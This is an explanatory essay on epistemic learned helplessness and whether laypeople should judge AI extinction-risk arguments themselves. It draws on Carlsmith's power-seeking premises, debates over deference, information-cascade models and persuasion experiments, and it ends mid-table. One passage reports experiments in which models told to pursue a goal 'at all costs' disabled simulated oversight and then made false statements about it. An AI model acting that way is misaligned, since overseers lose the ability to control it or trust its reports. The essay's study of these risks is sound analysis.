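# Epistemic Learned Helplessness and Whether Laypeople Should Assess AI Risk Arguments Themselves

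## What is epistemic learned helplessness, and why does it matter for AI risk?

Epistemic learned helplessness is the deliberate policy of not letting persuasive arguments change one's mind in a field where one has found one's judgement unreliable. Scott Alexander described it in a 2013 blog post, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he republished on Slate Star Codex in 2019. Someone who follows the policy may admit that she cannot find the flaw in an argument and still decline to believe its conclusion.

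Alexander's main example was ancient history, and the essay does not mention AI. The policy bears on AI because the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human control, reaches most people as an argument. A layperson (here, anyone without specialist training in AI or in forecasting its risks, however well educated) hears a chain of plausible steps from people who have spent years refining them, and hears equally fluent people deny the claim. She can try to work out who is right, or she can decide that her own judgment on the question deserves little weight.

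### Alexander's essay

The essay begins with a friend of Alexander's complaining that many people lack the skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander agreed, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and that experts could do the same to him in their own fields.

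Alexander had already had that experience as a young reader of pseudohistory. He gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrote ancient chronology and persuaded many educated readers. The book seemed so obviously correct to him that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he could not believe he had been so foolish. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted the book. This went on for several more rounds.

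He got out of this mainly by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them offered what looked like overwhelming evidence, but their theories excluded one another. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike, and at most one of these can be right. A reader who finds several incompatible theories convincing learns that his feeling of conviction is unreliable in that field, even if he knows nothing about the ancient Near East and has no idea which theory is true.

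Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years becoming an expert, so he chose to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now brings him a brilliant new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and keep his old view. He gave up direct assessment, which here means forming a belief by judging the premises and inferences of the arguments oneself. He relied instead on a proxy, which here means any indirect sign of the truth used in place of the arguments. His proxy was professional opinion, and another would be a person's record of accurate forecasts.

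He reserves this policy for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and in most matters he still trusts his own reasoning. He thinks less educated people need to apply it much more widely, since any politician or salesman could otherwise talk them into anything, and he calls taking ideas seriously the wrong strategy for "99% of people, 99% of the time". Even the cleverest people he knows do not live by the simulation argument (that we probably inhabit a computer simulation) or the doomsday argument (that our place in the sequence of human births suggests humanity will end fairly soon), although he has never heard a coherent refutation of either. He approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have checked them.

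Alexander also sees a drawback. He thinks people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong and publicise the possibility until everyone else considers it. If everyone developed the habit, society would lose these people. A commenter on the LiveJournal version said he would gladly accept more homeopaths in exchange for more independent thought. Alexander replied that relaxing the habit would produce many new terrorists and homeopaths for each person who improved. He gave no evidence for this ratio, though the case for the habit depends heavily on it.

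### Why convincingness might be no evidence

Alexander's justification is that if he knows false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should stick with his prior belief.

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. How far the evidence should move her depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Her new odds should be her prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose she gives a historical claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then reads an argument for it that convinces her. If arguments for true claims in this field convince her 80% of the time and arguments for false claims 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds become 2 to 9, and her probability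 rises to about 18%. If arguments for false claims also convince her 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%. Alexander believes he is in this second situation when he reads about the Bronze Age.

Someone who stays at 10% still allows a one-in-ten chance that the claim is true. Alexander writes that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right, which is more than his own reasoning supports. The difference between 10% and zero hardly matters for Bronze Age chronology, but it matters a great deal when the claim is about human extinction.

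The other caution came from the writer Gwern Branwen, in a comment on the original post. If half of a person's beliefs are false but 90% of the arguments she hears are true, she would do better to believe everything she hears, even if the false arguments are exactly as convincing as the true ones. So whether the policy works depends on which arguments reach a person as well as on how convincing they sound to her.

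### What the policy is not

Alexander borrowed the term "learned helplessness" from psychology, where it refers to something involuntary and harmful. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) describes the experiments behind it, including the early ones that Seligman and Maier ran in the 1960s. One group of dogs could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group received the same shocks as a partner in the first group, but could do nothing to stop them. Later the researchers put both groups, along with dogs that had received no shocks, in a box where they could escape shock by jumping a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump, and so did the dogs that had received none, but the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn.

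Researchers originally thought the helpless dogs had learned that the shock was equally likely to end whatever they did. They now think nearly the reverse, that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself and that animals can learn they have control. The original explanation resembles Alexander's parenthetical remark that an argument is equally likely to convince him whether or not it is true. But the dogs stayed passive in a new setting where a small effort would have let them escape. Alexander chose his policy, thinks it does him good, and tries to confine it to fields where he has seen his judgement fail. The comparison with the dogs is troubling only if someone applies the lesson of Velikovsky to a subject she could have understood.

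The policy also differs from general scepticism and closed-mindedness. Alexander shares the professors' beliefs about ancient history, where a sceptic would suspend judgement. He discounts only one kind of evidence, how persuasive he finds an argument, and only in some fields, whereas a person who is closed-minded about everything would not budge for any kind. His reasoning allows him to change his mind if the archaeologists change theirs.

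### The argument about AI

Writers on extinction risk from AI discuss two main routes, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). One runs through accidents and misuse, such as people using AI to create lethal pathogens. The other, more prominent in the literature, runs through AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the second as a series of premises about the period up to 2070. Merging his first two gives five:

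1. People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that plan ahead with a realistic grasp of what power would let them do. People will also have strong incentives to build them. *Critics expect technical barriers to stop progress first, or think that narrower tools will do the work.*
2. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. *Critics answer that language models already understand what people mean, so gross misreadings of human wishes are unlikely.*
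3. Some of the systems in use will seek power over people in highly damaging ways. *Critics deny that an agent will pursue power at any cost merely because power would be useful to it.*
4. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. *Critics expect smaller failures to come first, and people to respond by correcting or shutting down the systems.*
5. That outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. *A few philosophers disagree, for instance because our successors might be wiser than we are.*

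Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 52%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Their product is about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Much of the philosophical dispute concerns the second and third premises. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. He says that money would help him achieve his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. To conclude that AI would cause a catastrophe, defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to accept disempowering everyone, and Thorstad finds that they have not. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would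 infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

This argument is persuasive, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence written for policymakers, cites experiments in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, then made false statements about what they had done. So a model that can explain why an action is wrong may still do something similar. A critic can reply that the instruction invited the behaviour, and someone defending the argument for risk can answer that real users will give careless instructions too. A layperson following the exchange may well agree with whoever spoke last, as Alexander did when reading the debate over Velikovsky.

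### Why the argument is hard for a layperson

AI risk arguments are hard to assess partly because they have many steps. Their premises draw on machine learning, economics, politics and ethics, and few people can judge all of them. Modest changes to the probability of each premise add up to a large change in the result. When Carlsmith put low and high values into his own calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final estimate. Using fewer premises, however, can hide how many things have to go wrong. Refuting one premise doesn't refute the conclusion, because there are other arguments for it, such as those in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential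 risk*.

People also leave out steps of their arguments in conversation. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The arguments typically had four to seven premises, and 76% of the conclusions had at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated nearly all their factual claims but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. Disagreements about existential risk arose mainly from causal claims and forecasts, so a listener could check every stated fact and still miss the point in dispute.

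The event would also be unprecedented. Nobody has a record of earlier encounters with machines more capable than people, whereas archaeologists can test a theory of the Bronze Age against pottery and inscriptions. In one comparison by Koçak and colleagues, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about matters such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Carlsmith himself has a general worry that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

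The biggest obstacle to copying Alexander on AI risk is that the specialists disagree. He could defer to archaeologists about the Bronze Age because they broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so even the average expert view depends on which average is used.

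More recent estimates from individuals are no closer together. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three in a note. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says roughly 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures rest on different assumptions, so they cannot simply be averaged. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other experts consider such outcomes implausible.

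### The choice

One early reader of Alexander's essay, commenting on the LiveJournal post as celandine13, thought he had given up too soon and used AI as her example. She said she had once been confused about strong AI, so she read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers. She came away with a picture that she trusted but admitted was incomplete. Another commenter replied that he knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as self-aware and confident, and who thought global warming was a hoax.

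A layperson can follow celandine13 and assess the arguments directly, at the risk of being persuaded by a well-made but false one. If she follows Alexander and declines to assess them, she may ignore a sound warning about something that could kill her, and she still needs a prior belief about the danger to stick with. Alexander took his prior from the professors. On AI, she would have to decide which specialists to trust, or what else to rely on when they disagree.

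## Why might a layperson work through the AI risk arguments directly?

A layperson might work through the arguments because she hopes to get closer to the truth than she would by deferring, or because doing so will benefit other people. These reasons can conflict, since a habit can make one person slightly less accurate while making the group around her much more accurate. A benefit to the group therefore isn't necessarily a reason for her to trust her own conclusions.

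### Choosing whom to follow

A layperson who defers to specialists still has to judge which ones to trust, because they disagree too widely about AI risk for her to follow them all. Her reasons for choosing some over others will usually include some view about who argues better.

People who know the field also disagree about whom to trust. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalls being asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of rational choice. He gave a long chain of reasons about AI, but now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent more than twenty years on the dangers of AI, was working on it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this deference did harm, but he still calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI. Wei Dai replied in a comment that Yudkowsky had made mistakes that were obvious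 even at the time, such as thinking that a small team could win the race to build AI while also making it safe. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel complained that a post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's early death as virtually certain had a large effect on readers despite containing few real arguments. To decide how far to trust Yudkowsky, a newcomer will need a view on whether a small team could have built safe AI first, which is part of the question she hoped to avoid by deferring.

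She might answer that judging people is still easier than judging arguments. Benson-Tilsen makes this point himself in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025). He could not follow a technical dispute about the origin of COVID-19, but he could learn that an expert's credentials were fake, or that the expert's earlier arguments had sounded plausible and turned out wrong. This helps less with AI risk, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to use the result. Even so, if she has to choose between specialists, she has reason to learn only enough to choose, which may be much less than she would need to judge every premise.

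### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Direct assessment could also make her more accurate if established opinion is often wrong and she can tell when. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against what he calls modesty, roughly the view that a person shouldn't expect to know better than others because she may be deluding herself. He quotes a strong version from the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed starting from the majority view on most issues and leaving it only for good and convincing reasons.

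Yudkowsky opens with the example of the Bank of Japan. He had written in a draft that its monetary policy was deranged because it was creating too little money, and a friend asked how he could claim to know this. He begins his answer with the stock market, where thousands of well-paid people hunt for mispriced shares and soon find out whether they were right. Anyone who finds an error makes money by trades that also correct it, so an amateur who thinks he has spotted one is almost certainly mistaken. The Bank of Japan's governors, by contrast, earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who saw their mistake could not overrule them, and could not profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it. The mistake could therefore last for years even though people could see it. The general lesson is to ask whether anyone who can see an error also has the power and a motive to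 fix it.

Less than a month after Yudkowsky's exchange with his friend, the bank began creating money on a huge scale under a new governor. Real output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3%. Yudkowsky counts this as a success for his judgment, though he calls the example cherry-picked, and one burst of growth is weak evidence about its cause. He also admits that he was badly wrong to endorse Gary Taubes's theories about obesity. He got his criticism of the bank from economists' blogs, trusting writers whose earlier predictions had come true and whose logic seemed sound as far as he could follow it. Nobel laureates had made similar criticisms. He is therefore defending the choice of a side in a dispute between experts, partly on the arguments, and a layperson assessing AI risk would be doing the same.

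Applied to AI, his test gives reasons to doubt established opinion in both directions. Nobody gets rich by correcting an error about the chance of extinction, or gets quick feedback on whether they were right. AI companies gain if people underrate the danger, while people who have built careers on reducing it may be inclined to overrate it. Established opinion could easily be wrong, but she would have to look at the arguments to find out in which direction.

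One objection is that any crank can say the experts have bad incentives. Yudkowsky replies that cranks can misuse any rule of reasoning, just as people can write bad code in any programming language, and that this is no reason for everyone else to give up a good rule. But he warns careless readers, in the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

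Yudkowsky's reply works better for him than for most of his readers. He says he has studied probability theory and practised avoiding known biases, so he expects to do better than people who have not. A 2017 review of his book on the Bayesian Investor blog notes that people who claim to see society's mistakes ought to have decent evidence that their judgement is above average. Someone who has had Alexander's experience with Velikovsky has evidence of the opposite, at least in one field. Another reader suggested that Yudkowsky enter a forecasting tournament, which would have measured how well his approach works. It is also unclear how many people are as modest as the ones he criticises. One reviewer, in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, agreed with his main point but found it fairly obvious, and had never come across the extreme form of modesty.

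### The "AI Messiah" exchange

The same dispute later arose over AI risk itself. In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people trying to do the most good), Ryan Briggs (2022) imagined a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. The man says that people will have heaven on earth if they are ready, and will all die, or worse, if they are not. Briggs thought that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend, have the same form. He gave them almost no weight because humanity has heard many such claims and all have been wrong so far. Surveys of experts within the community that makes the claim would not change his mind much.

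One commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that a physicist who warned of atomic weapons in 1942 would also have sounded extreme, as would a doctor who called for a lockdown in January 2020. If those warnings belong in the same class, the record is much less one-sided. The objection is a good one, and it shows that Briggs's shortcut also requires some direct assessment, because deciding which past claims resemble the AI claim depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the AI claim.

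Another commenter, Thomas, conceded more to Briggs. He wrote that most people who meet a complicated argument are in a state of epistemic learned helplessness, and that this is often good, because real-life arguments are tricky and people fall for false ones. But he thought that this attitude, taken to an extreme, became excessive modesty. Someone who considered only how often people in her position are wrong would have to accept a one-in-three chance that she is asleep right now, since dreamers also think they are awake. Thomas, who was planning a career in AI safety, defended that choice by saying that his community had better habits of thought than average, such as inviting criticism and spending longer on hard questions. Briggs replied that they differed by degree and that he was closer to the humble end.

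The example of sleep shows that a person can have evidence about her own case that the general frequencies leave out, but it doesn't show that a layperson has such evidence about AI. Thomas could watch his colleagues reason, but a layperson who trusts them because he vouches for them is deferring again.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted epistemic learned helplessness in fields a person hasn't explored in depth, and noted that Alexander's own example was history. But the commenter objected to extending the attitude to everything that seems hard. An alignment researcher who keeps stopping to ask whether someone cleverer would reject her assumption will never follow a thought far enough to do good work. The commenter believed that a dismaying number of people had reached this state, but offered only an impression. The other person in the discussion replied that he worked through exotic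 hypotheticals all the time without needing to feel confident about them. A layperson can likewise follow an AI risk argument to its end and still decline to believe it.

### Knowing which events matter

Following an argument this way helps her see when news bears on it, even if she never accepts the conclusion. Alexander defers to experts about the Bronze Age but reasons for himself about AI. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks AI can already solve problems harder than most of that work, but that failings such as confusion and a lack of initiative hold it back. As a sign that AI is improving, he cites measurements by the evaluator METR, which estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

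Someone who knows Alexander's reasoning can see that a further rise in this length would support it and a plateau would count against it, while someone who remembers only "50% by 2034" has to wait for Alexander to revise the number. The first person can also see that the measurements concern only what AI systems can do, so they provide little evidence about Carlsmith's premise that some of them will seek power in highly damaging ways.

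A layperson who works through the argument may only half understand it and read too much into events, for example by treating every silly chatbot mistake as proof that the danger is exaggerated. One participant in the "AI Messiah" thread quoted advice that would help, which was to write the argument down step by step and mark the steps taken on trust, even if the entry is only "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" (Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on AI risk). She can then keep the belief while knowing what would change her mind.

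### Information cascades

A layperson who works through the arguments herself can also help other people. One reason involves information cascades, in which it is rational for people to ignore their own evidence and copy the choices of those before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simple model. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who looks into it privately gets the right answer 70% of the time. People announce in turn whether they accept the claim, without giving their reasons. In this case, the claim is false.

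1. Ann's reading misleads her, and she accepts the claim.
2. Bob's reading points the other way. It exactly cancels what he can infer from Ann's choice, so he tosses a coin and ends up accepting.
3. Carol's reading also suggests that the claim is false. But she knows that Ann had evidence for it and thinks that Bob probably did too. Putting everything together she gives the claim a 57% chance of being true, and she accepts.
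4. Dan knows that Carol would have accepted whatever she had read, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was. He accepts, and so does everyone after him.

Most of these people may have evidence that the claim is false, but they can't see one another's evidence. If *p* is the chance that one person's evidence points the right way, the chance that the eventual cascade is correct is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. When *p* is 70%, this comes to 75%, hardly better than each person would do alone. If they could see one another's evidence, later people would almost always be right. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) reports a similar result for people who repeatedly watch one another's choices. When the evidence follows a normal distribution, four people who share their evidence learn faster than a group of any size whose members see only each other's choices.

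Carol's case shows that what improves one person's accuracy can reduce the group's. If she had followed her own reading, her chance of being right would have fallen from 57% to 43%, but everyone after her could have learned from that reading. Bob could have helped the others without lowering his own chance of being right. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if he slightly overrates his own evidence, and so follows it instead of tossing a coin, decisions improve on average from Carol onwards. With the 70% figure, the chance of a correct cascade rises to about 81%.

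Alexander admits that society needs people who challenge established opinion. A commenter on Yudkowsky's book compared them to active traders, who make market prices more accurate but lose money as a group.

Benson-Tilsen believes that deference caused a failure of this kind among people worried about AI. He thinks they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build dangerous systems, partly because they were following Yudkowsky. This is one participant's interpretation, and we can't know what would have happened otherwise. An October 2022 survey described in *Deference on AI timelines* gives a more mixed picture. It asked 91 forum users whom they relied on most about when advanced AI would arrive, and the most common answers were themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Chatbots could become another source that many people defer to. In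 the model described in *AI Information Cascades*, wider use of an AI system makes a wrong cascade more likely when the system is less accurate than people's own evidence.

The case for everyone judging independently is weaker than the example of Ann and Bob suggests, because they gave only verdicts, whereas people who argue about AI often publish their reasons or state a probability. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades generally do not form when people can vary their choices finely enough to reflect their evidence. A group also needs relatively few independent judges. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, found that wrong cascades break if people occasionally ignore everyone else and act on their own evidence. The best number of such people grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of a million needs only about twice as many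 as a group of a thousand.

The few who work through the arguments need not believe their own conclusions. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, distinguishes the probability a person would give based only on her own assessment, say 80%, from the one she holds after considering other people's views, say 60%. He suggests that she usually keep the second for herself and report the first, which helps others combine opinions without counting anyone's twice. Benson-Tilsen recommends sharing both. A commenter on *Broad timelines*, a post about when advanced AI will arrive, leans towards stating the first kind of probability "to avoid deference cascades".

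A layperson could follow this advice on AI risk by working through the arguments and telling people what she concluded, while basing her own belief mostly on what others think. The group would get her evidence, and she would keep the protection of deferring. But the model assumes that each person's own assessment is right more than half the time. If hers is no better than a coin toss, which is roughly what Alexander thought about his own judgement of ancient history, she would only be adding noise.

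### What citizens are owed

Public policy gives a layperson a reason to work through the arguments even if doing so doesn't make her beliefs more accurate. Governments can restrict AI development or leave it alone, and laypeople will bear the consequences either way. If officials defend their choice only by saying whether their experts are worried, a citizen who doubts those experts cannot examine the decision. On this view, officials owe her reasons she can follow, and she can use them only if she is willing to think them through.

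Citizens accept the licensing of medicines without following the pharmacology, and this is reasonable because the specialists broadly agree and have a long record of trials behind them. Specialists do not broadly agree about the risk of extinction from AI, and they have no such record to rely on. They also have no special authority on the non-technical question of how much risk people should accept in return for better medicine or faster economic growth.

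A layperson can sometimes settle a policy question without settling the technical one. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of IVF. He does not know when a developing child gains a soul, and he would defer to neurologists and embryologists on many of the facts about a four-month-old fetus. But he finds IVF acceptable because he is sure that a seven-day-old embryo has no soul. Similarly, a citizen might decide that even a 1% chance of extinction justifies making companies test their systems, so she would not need to work out whether the true figure is 1% or 40%. She would still need a better estimate to judge a more drastic policy, such as a long halt to AI development, if she would support it only at the upper end of that range.

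A layperson who is owed reasons does not have to study them, and she may fairly leave that work to others if enough of them do it. If she does study them, her right to an explanation will be of limited use unless she can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

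## Can lay audiences tell strong arguments from weak ones?

Lay audiences can tell strong arguments from weak ones to some extent, at least when the arguments are short and the subject is familiar. A strong argument here is one that meets independent standards of good reasoning, whether or not it persuades people. If stronger arguments tend to convince people more, a layperson's conviction is some evidence about AI risk, and she would be wrong to ignore it completely.

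### Two routes to persuasion

Much of the research starts from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in a 1986 book. In this model, people can accept a claim by two routes. On the central route, they think hard about the arguments and accept the claim if their thoughts are mostly favourable. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or whether other people agree. The routes are the ends of a scale, and people can use some of each.

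How hard people think about an argument depends on their motivation and ability. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, explains that people try harder when an issue affects them personally, and that some people enjoy thinking more than others. Distraction reduces their ability to think an argument through, and experimenters have produced it by playing static over a recorded message or making listeners watch flashing lights. So does knowing little about the subject, which is the layperson's main problem with AI. She may care a great deal about whether AI will kill her, but she has little knowledge to compare with what she reads. The model therefore suggests that she will rely on cues even when she is trying to follow the arguments.

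Petty and Cacioppo tested the model with a proposal that university students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. They wrote nine strong arguments for the exam and nine weak ones. One strong argument was based on a study in which grades rose by 31% at Duke University after it introduced such an exam, but by only 8% at comparable universities without one. One weak argument was that the exam would make students more anxious, and another was that it would bring them more support from their parents. Across many experiments, the strong arguments had a bigger advantage over the weak ones when the issue mattered to readers. O'Keefe thought this should comfort anyone who teaches reasoning, since it suggests that the better argument sometimes wins.

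### How the researchers chose the strong arguments

Petty and Cacioppo found that people who think carefully are persuaded more by strong arguments, but how reassuring this is depends on what "strong" means. Before the main experiments, they asked people to think carefully about various arguments. They called an argument strong if it drew mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it drew mostly unfavourable ones. Their finding is therefore close to what they had assumed in choosing the arguments. O'Keefe compared it to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment had come out the other way, the researchers could have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments and kept their model.

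The experiments showed that people pay more attention to arguments on matters that affect them, but they couldn't show that people recognise good reasoning. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) points out in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a pretest shows only that one group of people found an argument strong, not whether they were right. For example, readers of Velikovsky would have rated his arguments as strong in a pretest.

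It is also unclear what the readers were responding to. Petty and Cacioppo had mixed together how probable an argument makes a consequence and how desirable that consequence would be. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, asked people to rate the exam arguments on both, and the strong and weak ones differed only in desirability. Higher starting salaries are more attractive than greater anxiety, and a student can see this without examining any evidence. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, found the same problem in other research. Some of the "weak" arguments described consequences that nobody would want, which made them arguments for the other side.

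O'Keefe accepts that the strong arguments in the original materials were also better by ordinary standards of reasoning, with more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. Researchers at the University of Nijmegen checked this in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002). For each of the eighteen arguments, two judges answered a standard list of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain the rise in grades. About 25% of the answers for the weak arguments counted against them, compared with 3% for the strong ones, and the weak arguments did worse on probability as well as desirability. The weak arguments therefore did have flaws in their evidence, which Areni and Lutz's participants had not noticed.

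### The Nijmegen experiment

The Nijmegen researchers then tested whether readers would respond to flawed reasoning alone. They gave 60 students a proposal for a new oral exam, supported by three advantages. Half the students read that their own university would introduce it the following year, and half that the University of Leiden would do so in about ten years. Within each half, some students read strong arguments and others read versions with one weakened piece of support for each advantage. The advantages themselves stayed the same:

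- **Better grades.** The weak version added that the university in the example had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could have caused the improvement.
- **Better teaching.** The strong version cited the Ministry of Education, and the weak version cited a teacher, who was in effect praising himself.
- **Higher starting salaries.** The strong version gave examples from two universities. The weak version gave one example, from a hotel and catering school.

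The flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who would supposedly have to sit the exam. The students also wrote down their thoughts about the proposal, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned the flaws.

The result for attitudes is weak evidence because each of the four groups had only 15 students. If the true effect was as large as the average in later experiments, comparing 15 students with 15 others would have detected it only about one time in five. The count of thoughts is stronger evidence, but it is a little less striking than it looks. Only half of the students were shown the added flaws, so about half of the 302 thoughts came from people who could not have mentioned them. The students were also asked for their thoughts on the subject, and some may have noticed a flaw without writing it down. Even so, a student who noticed that the tutorials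 might explain the better grades would have had an obvious point to write down.

A follow-up by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied both how desirable an argument's promised results were and how well the argument supported them. More desirable results made arguments more persuasive, but better support did not, regardless of how much the issue mattered to the reader. The researchers think weak support is harder to notice.

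This is a problem for laypeople assessing AI risk. Carlsmith and his critics disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, but hardly anyone denies that it would be terrible. If readers judge arguments mostly by how attractive or frightening the outcome is, they are relying on something the two sides largely agree on.

### Experiments with independent standards

Later researchers avoided the circularity by taking their standards from argumentation theory, which provides critical questions for common types of argument. When someone appeals to an expert, for example, one question is whether the claim falls within the expert's field. They can then write one version of an argument that passes this test and one that fails it, without first asking anyone which is more convincing.

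In one such experiment, 237 Americans and 231 Britons judged how probable they found a series of claims. Earlier participants had rated these claims as neither probable nor improbable, so that strong opinions would not get in the way. One was that playing computer games improves people's sense of direction. Depending on the version, participants saw one of these kinds of support, or none:

| Type of evidence | Higher quality | Lower quality |
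|---|---|---|
| Statistical | A study of 314 people, 78% of whom improved | A study of 46 people, 35% of whom improved |
| Expert | A professor of game research says so | A professor of linguistics says so |

On a five-point scale, the higher-quality evidence raised belief in the claims by an average of 0.32 points and the lower-quality evidence by 0.15. The British participants clearly responded to quality. The American result was in the same direction but not statistically significant, since a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. When asked directly, the Americans did rate the professors with relevant expertise higher, at 3.68 out of 5 for expertise compared with 2.78 for the others. But this difference had little effect on what they believed.

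The researchers combined their results with those of similar experiments in France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey. Across 26 effects, with a total sample of 5,052, the correlation between an argument's quality and people's acceptance of its claim was *r* = 0.197 (95% CI 0.146 to 0.248). The total counts some people more than once, but correcting for this barely changes the correlation. Experiments in France and Germany had also produced non-significant results, so the American result isn't unusual, and the average is a better guide than any single country's result.

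A correlation of 0.197 is small. Argument quality accounts for about 4% of the variation in how far people accept the claims. If we randomly pick one person who read a better argument and one who read a worse one, the first will be more convinced about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if quality made no difference. A person's conviction is therefore some evidence that an argument is good, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1. Alexander's claim that it is no evidence looks too strong for arguments like these.

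These figures also need careful reading, because "higher quality" only means better than the alternative. Neither of the studies about computer games mentions a comparison group, so a careful reader might reasonably be unmoved by both. That reader would lower the correlation despite being better at judging arguments than most of the participants. However, the differences between the arguments were about as obvious as researchers could make them. Each argument was a single sentence, and the difference between 314 people and 46 is easy to see.

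The older research gives a similar average. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects from experiments on the elaboration likelihood model and broadly confirmed the model's main prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Other researchers later reanalysed 13 comparisons of strong and weak arguments from Carpenter's data and got an average correlation of 0.19. They estimated that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.08 and 0.44, so the weaker arguments will occasionally do better. Since the model's tests have usually relied on pretests, the agreement between the two averages shouldn't add much confidence that people recognise sound reasoning.

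### Does arguing well make people more persuasive?

Another test is whether people who argue responsibly persuade more. If audiences rewarded evasion, a layperson would have reason to distrust whatever convinced her. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, collected the evidence from his own meta-analyses of studies in which researchers compared two versions of the same message.

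| What the persuader does | Studies | Average effect on persuasion (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| States the overall conclusion openly | 17 | 0.10 |
| Makes the recommendation specific | 18 | 0.10 |
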